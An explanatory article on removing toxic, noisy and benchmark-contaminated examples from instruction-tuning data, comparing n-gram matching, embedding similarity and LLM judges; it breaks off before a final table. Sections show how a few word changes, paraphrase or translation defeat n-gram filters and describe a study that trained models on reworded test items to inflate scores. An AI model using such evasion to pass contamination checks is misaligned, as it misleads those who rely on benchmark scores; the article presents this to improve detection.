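# Filtering toxic, noisy and contaminated examples from instruction-tuning data: n-gram and semantic-similarity methods and their limits

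## What is instruction-tuning data, and what is filtered out of it?

Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), is the further training of a language model on pairs of instructions and desired responses. After its initial training on large amounts of text from the web and elsewhere, a model can continue a passage but does not reliably answer a request. Instruction tuning teaches it to respond to requests such as those for a summary, a translation or a piece of code. Because the model learns to imitate the responses in the data, developers first try to remove toxic examples, which contain harmful content, noisy examples, which are faulty in some way, and contaminated examples, which match items in the tests later used to score the model.

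### The examples and the training

Each example in Alpaca, an early instruction-tuning dataset from Stanford, has an instruction, an optional input and an output. If the instruction is "Summarize the following article", the input is the article and the output is the summary. About 40% of the examples have an input, which is unnecessary for instructions such as a request for a poem.

Training works on the request (instruction and input together) and the response. For N examples with requests x and responses y, Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, gives the quantity that training minimises, the loss, as

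$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where θ stands for the model's parameters. The model reads the request and then assigns a probability to each successive token (a word or piece of a word) of the response. If it gives the next token in the response a probability of 0.01, that token adds about 4.6 to the loss. At a probability of 0.9 the token adds only 0.1. Training adjusts the parameters to bring the total down, which makes responses like those in the set more likely. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, a comparison of twelve public instruction sets, counted only the response's tokens and masked the request's, so that their models learned to answer requests and not to write them.

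If the set pairs a question with a wrong answer, training makes that answer more likely, just as it would a right one, because the formula has no term for truth or decency.

As few as 1,000 curated examples can turn a base model into one that follows instructions, according to *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026). Tuning seems to change mostly the model's style. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) cites Lin and colleagues, who compared models' word choices before and after tuning and found that most of the shifts were in stylistic words, such as discourse markers, while the knowledge came from the untuned model. The results of Wang and colleagues fit this. They tuned four base models of about 7 billion parameters on the same mixture of examples, and the average score ranged from 22.2 for OPT, which was pretrained on 180 billion tokens,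 to 45.7 for LLaMA-2, which was pretrained on 2 trillion.

The choice of examples still matters. Before tuning, LLaMA 13B solved 14.5% of the problems in a test of grade-school mathematics. It solved 40.0% after tuning on a set of step-by-step solutions, but only 4.0% after tuning on SuperNI, a set that researchers had converted from older language-processing datasets. Tuning can also cause forgetting, more invented facts and weaker safety guardrails, according to Zhao and colleagues. He, Xia and Henderson (2024) found in *What is in Your Safe Data?* that guardrails can weaken even when the examples contain no harmful content.

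### Where the examples come from

Instruction-tuning data comes from four main sources. Researchers convert existing task datasets by adding a written instruction before each item, people write examples from scratch, users share their chatbot conversations, and language models generate examples, often writing both the request and the response.

Alpaca is the best-known early set of model-written examples. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, prompted OpenAI's text-davinci-003 with samples from 175 instruction-output pairs written by people, and generated 52,000 new examples for less than $500. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model tuned on these examples performed about as well as text-davinci-003 in a blind comparison, winning 90 pairings to 89, though the only judges were five of the authors. The tuned model also picked up text-davinci-003's habit of giving short answers. It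 sometimes stated falsehoods, such as that Dar es Salaam is the capital of Tanzania. Taori and colleagues attributed such limitations to both the underlying model and the instruction data, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

A month later the software company Databricks published Dolly, a dataset written by its own employees. "We're trying to show the model how to behave," Databricks' chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, said in Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023). Thousands of employees wrote more than 15,000 records in eight categories, including brainstorming, classification and summarization. Databricks forbade them to use generative AI or any web source except Wikipedia. It kept the guidelines short so that people would finish the task, and acknowledged in the dataset's description that this might have made the records less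 consistent. The human-written data still contained basic errors, and according to its change log, Databricks later had to delete entries in which the response simply repeated the instruction.

Current sets are far larger and mix all these origins. Olmo 3 is a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the training data along with the models so outsiders can search it. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe two main instruction sets. Dolci Think SFT, with about 2.27 million prompts for the smaller model, teaches a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Dolci Instruct SFT, with about 2.15 million, teaches it to answer directly. The Instruct set takes about 302,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with chatbots, 7,000 from the volunteers of the OpenAssistant project and 90,000 from FLAN, which repackages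 older task collections. Models wrote much of the rest. For some 200,000 examples of tool use, they wrote the user's request, the tool's output and the assistant's reply. Even when a person wrote the prompt, a model usually wrote the answer. Ettinger and colleagues replaced responses from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with newer ones from GPT-4.1.

At this scale nobody reads the whole set, so the cleaning has to be automatic.

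### Toxic, noisy and contaminated examples

An example is toxic if, for instance, a user asks for a joke that ridicules immigrants and the response supplies one. The harm can be in the request, the response or both. If the response to an innocent question about a quarrel with a neighbour recommends violence, a filter that checks only the request will miss it. But a request for help with a burglary, followed by a refusal, is useful for safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. About 110,000 examples in Dolci Instruct SFT, some 5% of the set, come from three safety collections, and a filter that discarded every harmful request would remove many of them.

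A noisy example might ask for "good morning" in French and give the Spanish "Buenos días" as the response. Other noisy responses break off mid-sentence or answer a different question. Duplicates also count as noise, because they give one example extra weight without adding anything. However, Ettinger and colleagues deliberately kept sixteen copies of each mathematics prompt from one source, with varying responses, because a problem can have many good solutions.

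A benchmark is a fixed set of test items that researchers use to score and compare models. Training data is contaminated when it contains benchmark items or close equivalents of them. For example, a benchmark might ask how many hens a farmer has if he owns 12, sells 5 and buys 8. A training example about a girl who has 12 stamps, gives away 5 and receives 8 contaminates that item. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, distinguish exact duplicates from semantic duplicates. An exact duplicate contains the test item word for word, apart from formatting. A semantic duplicate, such as the stamp example, has different wording but the same logical core, so a model that learns to solve it can solve the test item.

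The stamp problem is polite, correct and complete, so a developer who inspected it by itself would find nothing wrong. It counts as contamination only if the developer uses that benchmark. The three searches therefore need different points of comparison. To find toxic text, a developer compares each example with text that people have already marked as harmful. To find noise, the developer needs a standard of quality, which changes with the task. A program can be run against test cases and a word limit is easy to check, but there is no such test for a poem. To find contamination, the developer needs a list of test items. This list is finite, but it goes out of date because any new benchmark may make old training examples contaminated.

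Contamination can happen without cheating, because benchmarks and instruction sets often draw on the same material. Ettinger and colleagues took some of the questions for Olmo 3's web-search examples from published benchmarks such as HotpotQA. AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended instruction following, includes 188 instructions from the evaluation set of Open Assistant, a project that also supplied one of the training sets that Wang and colleagues compared.

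### Training and test splits

The usual safeguard, which predates language models, is for dataset builders to divide the data into a training split, from which the model learns, and a test split, which is used only for scoring. Chopra, for instance, trained a model on 2,000 arithmetic problems from GSM8K and held back 100 to measure the effect.

A benchmark's problems are a sample used to estimate how a model will do on problems it has never seen. A model that has memorized the answers will get full marks, but its score no longer helps to predict how it will do on new problems. Spiesberger and colleagues tested the effect of training on benchmark items using MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. They split it in half and trained Olmo 3 on exact duplicates of the items in one half. Accuracy rose by about 17 percentage points on the half the model had seen and by 9 on the other half. A developer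 who tested the model only on the items it had seen would have reported nearly twice the improvement. Even the 9-point gain may overstate how much the model improved, since the gains in these experiments mostly did not extend to related benchmarks.

### Counting a filter's mistakes

A filter can mistakenly remove a good example (a false positive) or keep a bad one (a false negative). The invented counts below are for a set of 10,000 examples, 100 of them contaminated.

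| | Contaminated | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter removes | 60 | 90 (false positives) | 150 |
| Filter keeps | 40 (false negatives) | 9,810 | 9,850 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of removed examples that deserved removal, here 60 of 150, or 40%. Recall is the share of bad examples that the filter removed, here 60 of 100, or 60%. The overall share of correct decisions is a poor measure of a filter when bad examples are rare. This filter is correct in 98.7% of cases, but a filter that removed nothing would be correct in 99%.

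A filter with low precision can discard many uncontaminated examples. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes an open multilingual model, reports removing 60,367 of the 346,751 examples (17.4%) in one multilingual source because they matched evaluation benchmarks. Most of these were false positives, which the paper describes as common for multilingual data. The same filtering removed only 47 of the 219,223 examples in a second multilingual source, so the language mix alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Because removals can include many false positives, their number alone does not show how much contamination a dataset contained.

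Recall is harder to measure because a developer can read through what a filter removed, but the examples it missed are scattered among everything it kept. One option is to label a sample by hand. Spiesberger and colleagues labelled 190 pairs of training and test items to check an LLM judge, a language model prompted to decide whether two items are equivalent. The judge identified at least 96% of the pairs labelled as exact or fully equivalent, but it missed 30.4% of the partial matches for one programming benchmark and 16.5% for another.

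The same judge wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates. At that 5.5% rate, a filter would wrongly remove about 545 of the 9,900 clean examples in the table, more than five times the number of contaminated examples.

### The order of the steps

For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues first collected prompts and generated or replaced the responses. They then filtered out examples with incomplete reasoning, excessive repetition, code that failed its test cases, or requests that a text model cannot meet, such as those for images. Toxicity classifiers, which score text for harmful content, also fit at this stage because they too need only the example itself. In the next step, mixing, the developers trained trial models on different combinations of sources to see what each source contributed. Finally, they decontaminated the data by searching it for benchmark items and removing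 the matches. They used n-gram matching, which looks for runs of consecutive words that a training example shares with a test item.

Other developers order the steps differently. The *Apertus 1.5* developers, for example, removed matches from each source before mixing the sources. It matters more that no step after decontamination writes new text. A model that rewrites or extends examples at that stage may reproduce a test question from its own training data, and no filter would then remove the question before the new model trains on it.

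## How does n-gram matching find test questions in training data?

N-gram matching works because long runs of words rarely recur by chance. Two people who write about the same subject will often use the same three or four words in a row, but rarely the same thirteen (a 13-gram). If a training example shares a long run with a benchmark question, someone probably copied one from the other, or both from a common source. According to *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), the method became standard for pretraining data with OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Developers now run it on instruction-tuning data too.

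### Building an index of the test items

The program first normalises the text so that differences in formatting do not hide a copy. In *MiST*, Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues (2026) filter training data for cybersecurity models by converting all text to lower case and removing punctuation and symbols. In mathematics, this makes "7 + 5" and "7 − 5" identical. The developers of *MixtureVitae* (2025), an open pretraining dataset, also deleted common English words so that the remaining runs of words would carry more content. For the formal theorem-proving model in *daVinci-Prover* (2026), the developers kept only the statement of each theorem and masked its name, because a theorem is the same problem under any name.

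Next, the program slides a window of n words along each test item, one word at a time, and records every run. An item of L words gives L − n + 1 runs. Ovadia and colleagues took 27,201 pieces of text from their benchmarks, including questions, reference answers and task instructions, and obtained about 467,000 different 13-grams.

The program stores these runs as hashes. A hash function turns a text of any length into a number of fixed size, and the same text always gives the same number. The program can therefore check whether a run is on the list without reading through the list. Ovadia and colleagues had about 3.5 million training examples, and checking each against 27,201 pieces of benchmark text would take some 94 billion comparisons. With hashes, the program looks up each run in the training data once, however many benchmarks the list covers.

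A set of hashes shows only that an n-gram occurs somewhere in the benchmarks. An inverted index also records which test items contain each n-gram, so developers can see which question a training example matches.

### Scanning and scoring the training set

The program normalises each training example in the same way and looks up its runs. Developers must choose which parts of the example to scan. Ovadia and colleagues joined all the turns of a conversation, so their filter covered the assistant's words as well as the user's. The filter described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) scanned only the user's turn, which saves work but would miss a test question that a model had written into its response.

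Decon, a tool that Ettinger and colleagues wrote for Olmo 3, starts by looking up runs sampled at regular intervals instead of every run. If the sampled runs are n words long and start s words apart, at least one is certain to fall entirely within any copied passage of n + s − 1 words or more. With 5-word runs starting 10 words apart, that minimum is 14 words.

Once the program has found a shared run, it needs a rule for whether the overlap is large enough to count. Under the simplest rule, one shared run is enough. Ovadia and colleagues used this rule with 13-grams, as did the developers in *Tmax* (2026), who built training tasks for agents that work in a command-line terminal. The alternative is to score how much of the test item the training example shares. A general form of such a score is

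$$S = \frac{\sum_{g \in M} w(g)}{\sum_{g \in Q} w(g)}$$

where Q is the set of n-grams in the test item, M is the subset that also occurs in the training example, and w(g) is the weight of the n-gram g. If every weight is 1, S is simply the share of the item's n-grams that the example contains, which is how the Nemotron developers measured verbatim overlap. If rare n-grams have larger weights, a phrase such as "which of the following is the most likely", which occurs in hundreds of exam questions, adds little to the score.

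In the last step, most developers delete the whole training example, not just the matching words, because the rest of a copied problem is usually its solution. The *daVinci-Prover* developers had cut long examples into pieces and repeated some of them, so they deleted every piece and every copy of a matching example.

The other option is to keep the training data and drop the matching test items. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* for models they had already trained. Of 36,934 test items, 161 shared a 13-gram with one of their pretraining corpora, so they rescored the models without them. This avoids retraining, but it makes the test smaller, and only people who can search the training data can do it.

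### K2-Horizon and other published rules

*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes how the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence adapted Ettinger and colleagues' decon tool to filter training data for its K2-Horizon family of six open models. The developers first split each test item into a question, an answer and, where there is one, a passage, so that a document that copies only the question scores lower than one that also copies the answer and passage. The program then looks for any run of 8 tokens that a training document shares with a test item, and extends the match token by token to see how far the copying goes. The score gives more weight to rare n-grams, and short items have to match more closely than long ones. The developers deleted every document that scored 0.85 or higher and logged each deletion.

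The developers scanned all their data for test questions from 208 benchmarks. The highest contamination rate in any source was 0.026% of documents, in a set of reasoning examples written in the style of instruction-tuning data. In 35 of the 37 datasets with any match, the rate was 0.01% or lower. The developers' main count of removals has 197,149 matches in 88,625 documents, excluding two sources they had not finished cleaning. About 172,000 of these matches scored 0.95 or higher, so most were nearly word for word.

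Published rules differ in what they compare and how much overlap they require. For GPT-4, OpenAI removed spaces and symbols, drew three random 50-character substrings from each test item and searched the training data for them. According to *Optimsyn* (2026), one mode of the Allen Institute's toolkit for its Tülu models finds shared 5-grams and measures the fraction of the test item's tokens they cover.

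| Filter | Text compared | What counts as a match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 13 words | One shared run |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 50 characters | Any one of three random substrings |
| Olmo 3's decon tool (2025) | Sampled runs, 5 tokens by default | A sampled run that is also in a benchmark |
| Tülu toolkit, as used in *Optimsyn* | 5 tokens | Shared runs cover more than a set fraction of the item |
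| Ovadia and colleagues (2026) | 13 words | One shared run |
| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | 8 and 13 words | Half the question's runs, or similar embeddings, send the pair to an LLM judge |
| *K2-Horizon* | 8 tokens | A weighted score of 0.85 or higher |

The numbers in the second column are not directly comparable, because a token is often shorter than a word. Eight tokens are about six words of ordinary English. The K2-Horizon developers raised decon's default from 5 tokens to 8 to require a longer overlap for a match. The *Tmax* developers note that a larger n produces fewer spurious matches. It also makes a copied question easier to miss.

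### How few changes hide a question

Suppose a benchmark contains this 20-word question: "A farmer with 12 hens sells 5 at the market and buys 8 more. How many hens does he have?" It has 20 − 13 + 1 = 8 different 13-grams. The first covers words 1 to 13 and the last covers words 8 to 20, so all eight contain words 8 to 13, "at the market and buys 8". If a training example repeats the question with "fair" in place of "market", it shares no 13-gram with the test item, although the arithmetic and the answer are the same. Any other single change within words 8 to 13 would have the same effect.

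Changing one word cannot prevent an 8-gram match, because the question has thirteen 8-grams and a single word belongs to at most eight of them. Changing two words can prevent a match if they are in the right places, for example by replacing "sells" (word 6) with "loses" and "more" (word 14) with "others". The longest unchanged run is then seven words.

| Training example | Shared 13-grams, of 8 | Shared 8-grams, of 13 | Words covered by shared 5-grams, of 20 |
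|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 8 | 13 | 20 |
| "fair" for "market" | 0 | 5 | 19 |
| "loses" for "sells", "others" for "more" | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| The girl with 12 stamps | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Defeating n-gram matching on a text of L words takes ⌊L/n⌋ well-placed word changes (L divided by n, rounded down). Changing every nth word leaves no unchanged run longer than n − 1 words. At least ⌊L/n⌋ changes are needed because the text contains that many non-overlapping runs of n words, and each must have a word changed. A 100-word problem therefore takes 7 changes to escape 13-grams, 12 to escape 8-grams and 20 to escape 5-grams. A person or model that rewords a problem will usually change more words than that without trying to hide anything.

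This rule assumes that one shared run is enough for a match. A filter that requires a minimum share of matching n-grams is easier to evade. After the change from "market" to "fair", the example still has 5 of the 13 8-grams, or 38%, which is below a threshold of one half.

Matching short runs and measuring how many words they cover works better on light edits, as the last column shows. After two changes, shared 5-grams still cover 18 of the 20 words. But no choice of n helps with the stamp problem from the previous section, worded as "A girl with 12 stamps gives away 5 and receives 8. How many stamps does she have?" It has the same solution as the farmer's problem, but the two share no run longer than two words.

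N-gram matching also misses very short items. An item with fewer than n words has no n-grams, so a 13-gram filter cannot find a 12-word question even if the training set contains an exact copy. Deleting common words leaves more items too short to match. With a typical list of such words, the farmer's question shrinks to about ten words ("farmer 12 hens sells 5 market buys 8 many hens"), and a 13-gram index would have no entry for it.

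### Matches that are not leaks

Two texts can share a run of words for innocent reasons, such as quoting the same passage. Kim and colleagues searched samples of up to a million documents from each of four pretraining corpora for 13-grams from twelve benchmarks. For nine of the benchmarks, fewer than 0.3% of the items matched in any sample. The exceptions were BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), SciQ (science questions) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects). In FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages, 11.25% of BoolQ items, 4.91% of SciQ items and 1.39% of MMLU items matched.

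Kim and colleagues attribute these matches to overlap with encyclopedic passages, not to leaked answers. This is convincing for BoolQ, because the model gets the passage during the test anyway, and having seen it before does not reveal whether the answer is yes or no. The evidence is weaker for the other two benchmarks. The index contained passages, questions and answer options but not the correct answers, so the search could not have found an answer key. They also say they cannot rule out an effect on SciQ and MMLU, where the corpus with the most matches also produced the highest scores.

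From a corpus of 630 million documents, Kim and colleagues deleted the roughly 800,000 (0.13%) that shared a 13-gram with any of the benchmarks. They then reran three data-selection methods and trained a new model on each selection. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell by 0.2 percentage points for one model and rose by about 0.5 for the other two, changes no larger than the usual variation between runs. Deleting these documents from a large web corpus therefore seems to have little effect on accuracy. It might matter more for a small instruction dataset in a specialised field, where the matching examples may be a large part of the material on a subject.

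Ovadia and colleagues' pipeline removed about 3.78% of its candidate cybersecurity examples, some 145 times the highest rate in *K2-Horizon*. A model had written most of the removed examples from public records of software vulnerabilities and attack methods, and their wording sometimes overlapped with benchmark questions about the same records. Two texts on one vulnerability will both give its identifier, official title and affected product, and these alone can come to 13 words. Some of the removed examples may have given away answers, but others probably just described the same subject. The difference between 3.78% and 0.026% is therefore weak evidence of which training set was more contaminated, because Ovadia and colleagues removed an example for a single shared run of words, while *K2-Horizon* required a near-copy.

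Shared templates also cause false matches. Ovadia and colleagues included the benchmarks' task instructions in their index. One of their test prompts ends with a 21-word instruction to put only the letter of the best option on the last line, which contains nine 13-grams. If the index includes this instruction, the filter will remove any training example that ends with the same sentence, whatever its question is about.

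Longer training documents are also more likely to match a benchmark by accident. In *Beyond Rephrasing*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) generated 686,000 synthetic textbooks and deleted any that shared a single 13-gram with a benchmark. A typical book had about 44,000 tokens, and one stock sentence could get it deleted, but the filter removed only 579 books.

To reduce false matches, *MixtureVitae* filtered exam instructions and other boilerplate out of the index. It also deleted from the index every 13-gram that occurs in both the training and test splits of a benchmark, on the reasoning that only the remaining 13-grams are specific to the test. This removes templates, but also any test question that the benchmark's builders accidentally put in both splits. *daVinci-Prover* confirmed a match automatically only if the theorem's statement had at least 20 tokens and 80 characters, and left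 looser resemblances for a person to review.

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule to filter prompts for creative writing, instruction following and decision support. Such prompts often share phrases because they ask for the same kind of document. The researchers removed a prompt if it matched a test item exactly after normalisation, or if it shared both n-grams and a specific detail with the item, such as a quoted title, a named person or organisation, or a source document. They removed 27 of the 12,999 prompts, all from one collection of writing tasks.

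This rule should produce very few false positives, but it will miss a test prompt whose names and title have been changed, even when most of the remaining text is the same. Those are likely to be the first things someone changes when adapting a prompt.

### Why a low removal rate does not show that a set is clean

Removal rates are usually shares of the training set, which is far larger than a benchmark, so a low rate can still mean that much of a benchmark has leaked. If a set of 2 million examples contained each of the 500 questions in MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, exactly once, the whole test would have leaked, but only 0.025% of the examples would be contaminated. This is almost exactly the highest rate that *K2-Horizon* reports, and its developers removed 1,619 matches with MATH-500 items, an average of more than three per question. *daVinci-Prover* reports that matching examples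 made up at most 0.034% of the tokens in its data but covered 29 of the 2,137 test problems, or 1.36%.

The share of test items that match training data is the more useful number, and it can be high. Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, which covers several open web corpora, lists 28.4% of MMLU items as contaminated in DCLM-baseline, a filtered web corpus. Kim and colleagues found matches for 0.64% of MMLU items in their sample of DCLM data. Sample size may not explain the whole gap, since the two searches used different matching rules, but a search of a million documents can't show what is in the rest of a corpus.

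Developers also can't assume that a clean result for one web crawl will hold for the next. The same monitor lists 0.7% of the items in GSM8K, the test of grade-school mathematics, as contaminated in one crawl from 2025, 74.2% in the next crawl on its list, and 7.3% in the one after that.

A rate also depends on the list of benchmarks. The K2-Horizon developers searched for 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 on which they report results, which protects their own published scores. Anyone who later tests the models on one of the other benchmarks may be using questions that the scan found and the developers left in the training data. For the middle stage of Olmo 3's training, Ettinger and colleagues removed matches with any split of any benchmark in their evaluation suite, including the training splits, some of which they had used as extra test questions.

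The most important limit is that the filter counts only examples that meet its rule, so a rate of zero does not prove that the training data is free of test questions. The *Tmax* developers found no 13-gram overlap between their training tasks and two benchmarks, but they compared only the task descriptions, so the same task with a new description would not have counted. Tao and colleagues call their counts upper bounds on leakage because a single shared run may be a coincidence. That holds for copied text, but they also say their check does not rule out paraphrases, so the true amount of leaked material could be higher than their count.

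The K2-Horizon developers say that their filter will not find paraphrased or translated items. Translation is the extreme case because it replaces nearly every word. In a French version of the farmer's question, almost nothing but the numbers 12, 5 and 8 would match. *MultiSynt/MT* warns that translated test items can still inflate scores.

Developers who rewrite or translate text themselves can avoid part of the problem by searching the originals before the wording changes. For a controlled experiment, the *MultiSynt/MT* developers decontaminated the English documents before translating them, although they did not decontaminate the corpus they released. Ovadia and colleagues matched by identifier, so later rewording could not bring back the records they removed. Before any model wrote examples from their source material, they deleted the vulnerability records that two of their benchmark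 tasks used, along with code records whose fixes also appeared in a third benchmark. This works only when test items have identifiers and the developer controls the rewriting. If someone else has already paraphrased a question and posted it online, the developer has no original to search.

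## Can embeddings and language-model judges catch what n-grams miss?

An n-gram filter finds nothing when a training example asks a test question in different words or in another language. Embeddings let developers search by meaning. They catch many paraphrases and translations, but they also flag many harmless examples that only share a subject with the test. Some developers use embeddings only to shortlist pairs of training examples and test questions, then have a language model decide which pairs are duplicates.

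### How a text becomes a list of numbers

An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. It splits the text into tokens and computes a list of numbers for each token, based on the token and the words around it. It then combines these lists into one, often by averaging them. The embedding usually has a few hundred to a few thousand numbers, however long the text is.

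Developers train the model on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer or two versions of the same sentence. The model learns to give such pairs similar lists of numbers and randomly chosen texts dissimilar ones. A single number in a list rarely means anything to a person, so developers only compare whole lists.

The usual comparison is cosine similarity. For two embeddings a and b it is

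$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

Suppose a model gave each text only three numbers: (2, 1, 2) for the farmer's question about hens, (1, 2, 2) for the problem about the girl's stamps, and (2, −2, 1) for an omelette recipe. For the farmer and the stamps, the top of the fraction is 2×1 + 1×2 + 2×2 = 8. Each square root is 3, so the cosine is 8/9, or 0.89. For the farmer and the recipe it is 4/9, or 0.44. A filter that flags everything above 0.8 would flag the stamp problem, which n-gram matching misses, and keep the recipe.

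### Searching for the nearest training examples

A semantic-similarity filter embeds every training example and test item once, then uses nearest-neighbour search to rank the training examples by their cosine similarity to each test item. Developers can take every example above a fixed similarity threshold, which may return nothing for one test item and thousands of examples for another. They can also take the k nearest examples, though none of them may be a duplicate.

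A test question inside a long conversation has little effect on the conversation's average embedding, so developers often split long texts into pieces first. When Spiesberger and colleagues searched the training data of Olmo 3, they used pieces of 50 to 2,048 tokens and compared each test item with about 350 million of them.

Embedding the texts takes most of the compute, because the model has to read every one, while each comparison afterwards takes only some multiplication and addition. Spiesberger and colleagues embedded about 260 GB of text, nearly all of it a 1% sample of the pretraining data, with a model of 8 billion parameters. This took about two days on eight H100 GPUs. At the same speed, the full pretraining data would have taken more than six months, which they write was beyond their budget. Olmo 3's instruction, preference and reinforcement-learning sets came to only 4.4 GB together,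 which would take less than an hour on the same GPUs.

*IronLLM* (2026), which describes small language models for robots and other devices, searched the pretraining corpus with 5-grams and used embeddings only on the instruction-tuning set.

### Why no threshold suits every benchmark

The simplest embedding filter deletes any text whose similarity to benchmark content exceeds a threshold. Neema, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) used one in *From Amateur to Master*. They had a model write about 32 million tokens of synthetic textbooks and exam-style questions on five subjects in which small models did badly on MMLU, then removed any text with a cosine similarity above 0.9 to MMLU content. Because the material covered the same subjects as the test, a much lower threshold could have deleted a good part of what they wanted to keep, but a threshold of 0.9 leaves in any paraphrase that scores 0.85.

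Questions on a narrow subject resemble one another whatever they ask, which makes it hard to set a similarity threshold. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, compared different questions within the same MMLU subject. In abstract algebra, many pairs of unrelated questions had a cosine similarity above 0.4, probably because they use the same small vocabulary of groups, rings and primes. A threshold of 0.4 would flag all of these pairs. A threshold of 0.8 works for algebra but would often miss reworded sociology questions.

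Translation makes duplicates even harder to detect. With an embedding model trained mainly on English, almost none of the Chinese translations of the test questions reached a similarity of 0.5 with the originals. Two different algebra questions in English can therefore score as more similar than a question and its translation, and then no threshold can separate the duplicates from the rest.

The same similarity threshold gives different results with different embedding models. Yang and colleagues searched for programming tasks with a threshold of 0.9 for one model and 0.6 for another. Spiesberger and colleagues tested UniXcoder, an embedding model for code, on pairs they had already confirmed as duplicates of MBPP tasks, and a threshold of 0.8 caught 0.2% of them. With the larger embedding model they used for their own search, most pairs above 0.8 were duplicates.

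### Rewriting the test so that n-grams cannot find it

Yang and colleagues ran the first systematic test of these methods on paraphrased benchmark questions. A strong model such as GPT-4 reworded each test item without changing its meaning, and tried again if an n-gram detector still found a match. For MMLU, they instructed the model to change the word order and not to repeat more than five words in a row. In one GSM8K problem, "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day" became "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day".

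For HumanEval, a set of 164 Python tasks, the model renamed variables, replaced one kind of loop with another and added code that does nothing. The researchers also had MMLU translated into Chinese and HumanEval into five other programming languages, including C and JavaScript.

They then trained Llama 2 models on the reworded test questions and scored them on the originals. For the programming tasks they used CodeLlama, a version of Llama 2 for code. The scores below are for the 13-billion-parameter models.

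| Training data | MMLU | HumanEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 54.8 | 36.0 | 28.7 |
| Test items reworded in the same language | 85.9 | 81.1 | 95.3 |
| Test items translated (Chinese for MMLU, C for HumanEval) | 80.9 | 48.2 | – |
| The test items themselves | 100 | 100 | 100 |

GPT-4 scored 67.0 on HumanEval at the time. The LMSYS blog post presenting the results, *Catch me if you can!*, first announced a 13-billion-parameter model that matched GPT-4 and had passed OpenAI's contamination check, and then explained the trick.

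These scores are close to the worst case. For MMLU, the models trained on the reworded test 16 times, whereas a real instruction set has a few paraphrases among hundreds of thousands of other examples. The experiment shows that a model can learn the answers from paraphrases that an n-gram filter passes as clean, but it doesn't measure how much ordinary contamination raises a score.

### What each detector caught

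To compare detectors, Yang and colleagues put together 200 pairs of questions, of which 100 were a test item with its reworded version and 100 were random. They scored each detector by F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

F1 is 1 for a perfect filter and falls towards 0 if either precision or recall is poor. The invented filter in the first section, with a precision of 40% and a recall of 60%, has an F1 of 0.48. Guessing at random on these pairs gives an F1 of 0.5.

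The table gives results for three MMLU subjects, with the reworded English version first and the Chinese version second. Both embedding models used a threshold of 0.5.

| Detector | Abstract algebra | Sociology | US history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-gram overlap | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Embeddings, mainly English model | 0.985 / 0.179 | 0.985 / 0.020 | 0.805 / 0 |
| Embeddings, multilingual model | 0.934 / 0.939 | 0.985 / 1 | 0.111 / 0.985 |
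| Embeddings, then a GPT-4 judge | 0.960 / 0.990 | 0.940 / 0.950 | 0.970 / 0.980 |

The zeros for n-grams are weak evidence of how often n-grams miss natural paraphrases, because the researchers reworded the questions until an n-gram detector missed them. The results for embeddings are more informative. In algebra and sociology, the mainly English embedding model did slightly better than the judge on the English paraphrases but failed on the translations. The multilingual model found nearly all the Chinese versions of the history questions but only about 6 of the 100 English paraphrases. Yang and colleagues do not explain this discrepancy. A developer who tested the multilingual model only on sociology would not have discovered it.

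Unlike the other methods, the judge did well in every subject tested. It was also the only method with no false positives on these pairs, so its F1 of 0.940 in sociology means it found about 89 of the 100 paraphrases.

Results on HumanEval were similar. The two embedding models scored 0.903 and 0.938 when the rewritten program was still in Python, but 0.438 and 0.774 when it was in C. The judge scored 0.974 on the C versions.

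A test with equal numbers of duplicates and random pairs makes every detector look better than it would on real data, where duplicates are far rarer. A filter that finds 97 of 100 paraphrases and wrongly flags 1 of 100 random pairs has an F1 of 0.98. If the same filter checks 10,000 pairs of which 4 are duplicates, it will find the 4 and wrongly flag about 100 others, so only about 4% of the pairs it flags will be duplicates.

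### Retrieving candidates, then asking a judge

Yang and colleagues proposed a two-step remedy and released it as a free tool. For each test item, the tool retrieves the k training examples with the highest cosine similarity. It then prompts a strong language model to judge, true or false, whether each retrieved example is a reworded version of the test item.

Because k is fixed, the method needs no threshold, and the number of calls to the judge depends on the size of the benchmark, not the training set. CodeAlpaca, a set of programming instructions that an OpenAI model wrote, has about 20,000 examples. Comparing all of them with the 164 HumanEval tasks would take about 3.3 million calls, compared with 164 when k = 1.

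Yang and colleagues ran the tool on public training sets. These are the instruction-tuning sets with the most matches, along with two in which matches were rare:

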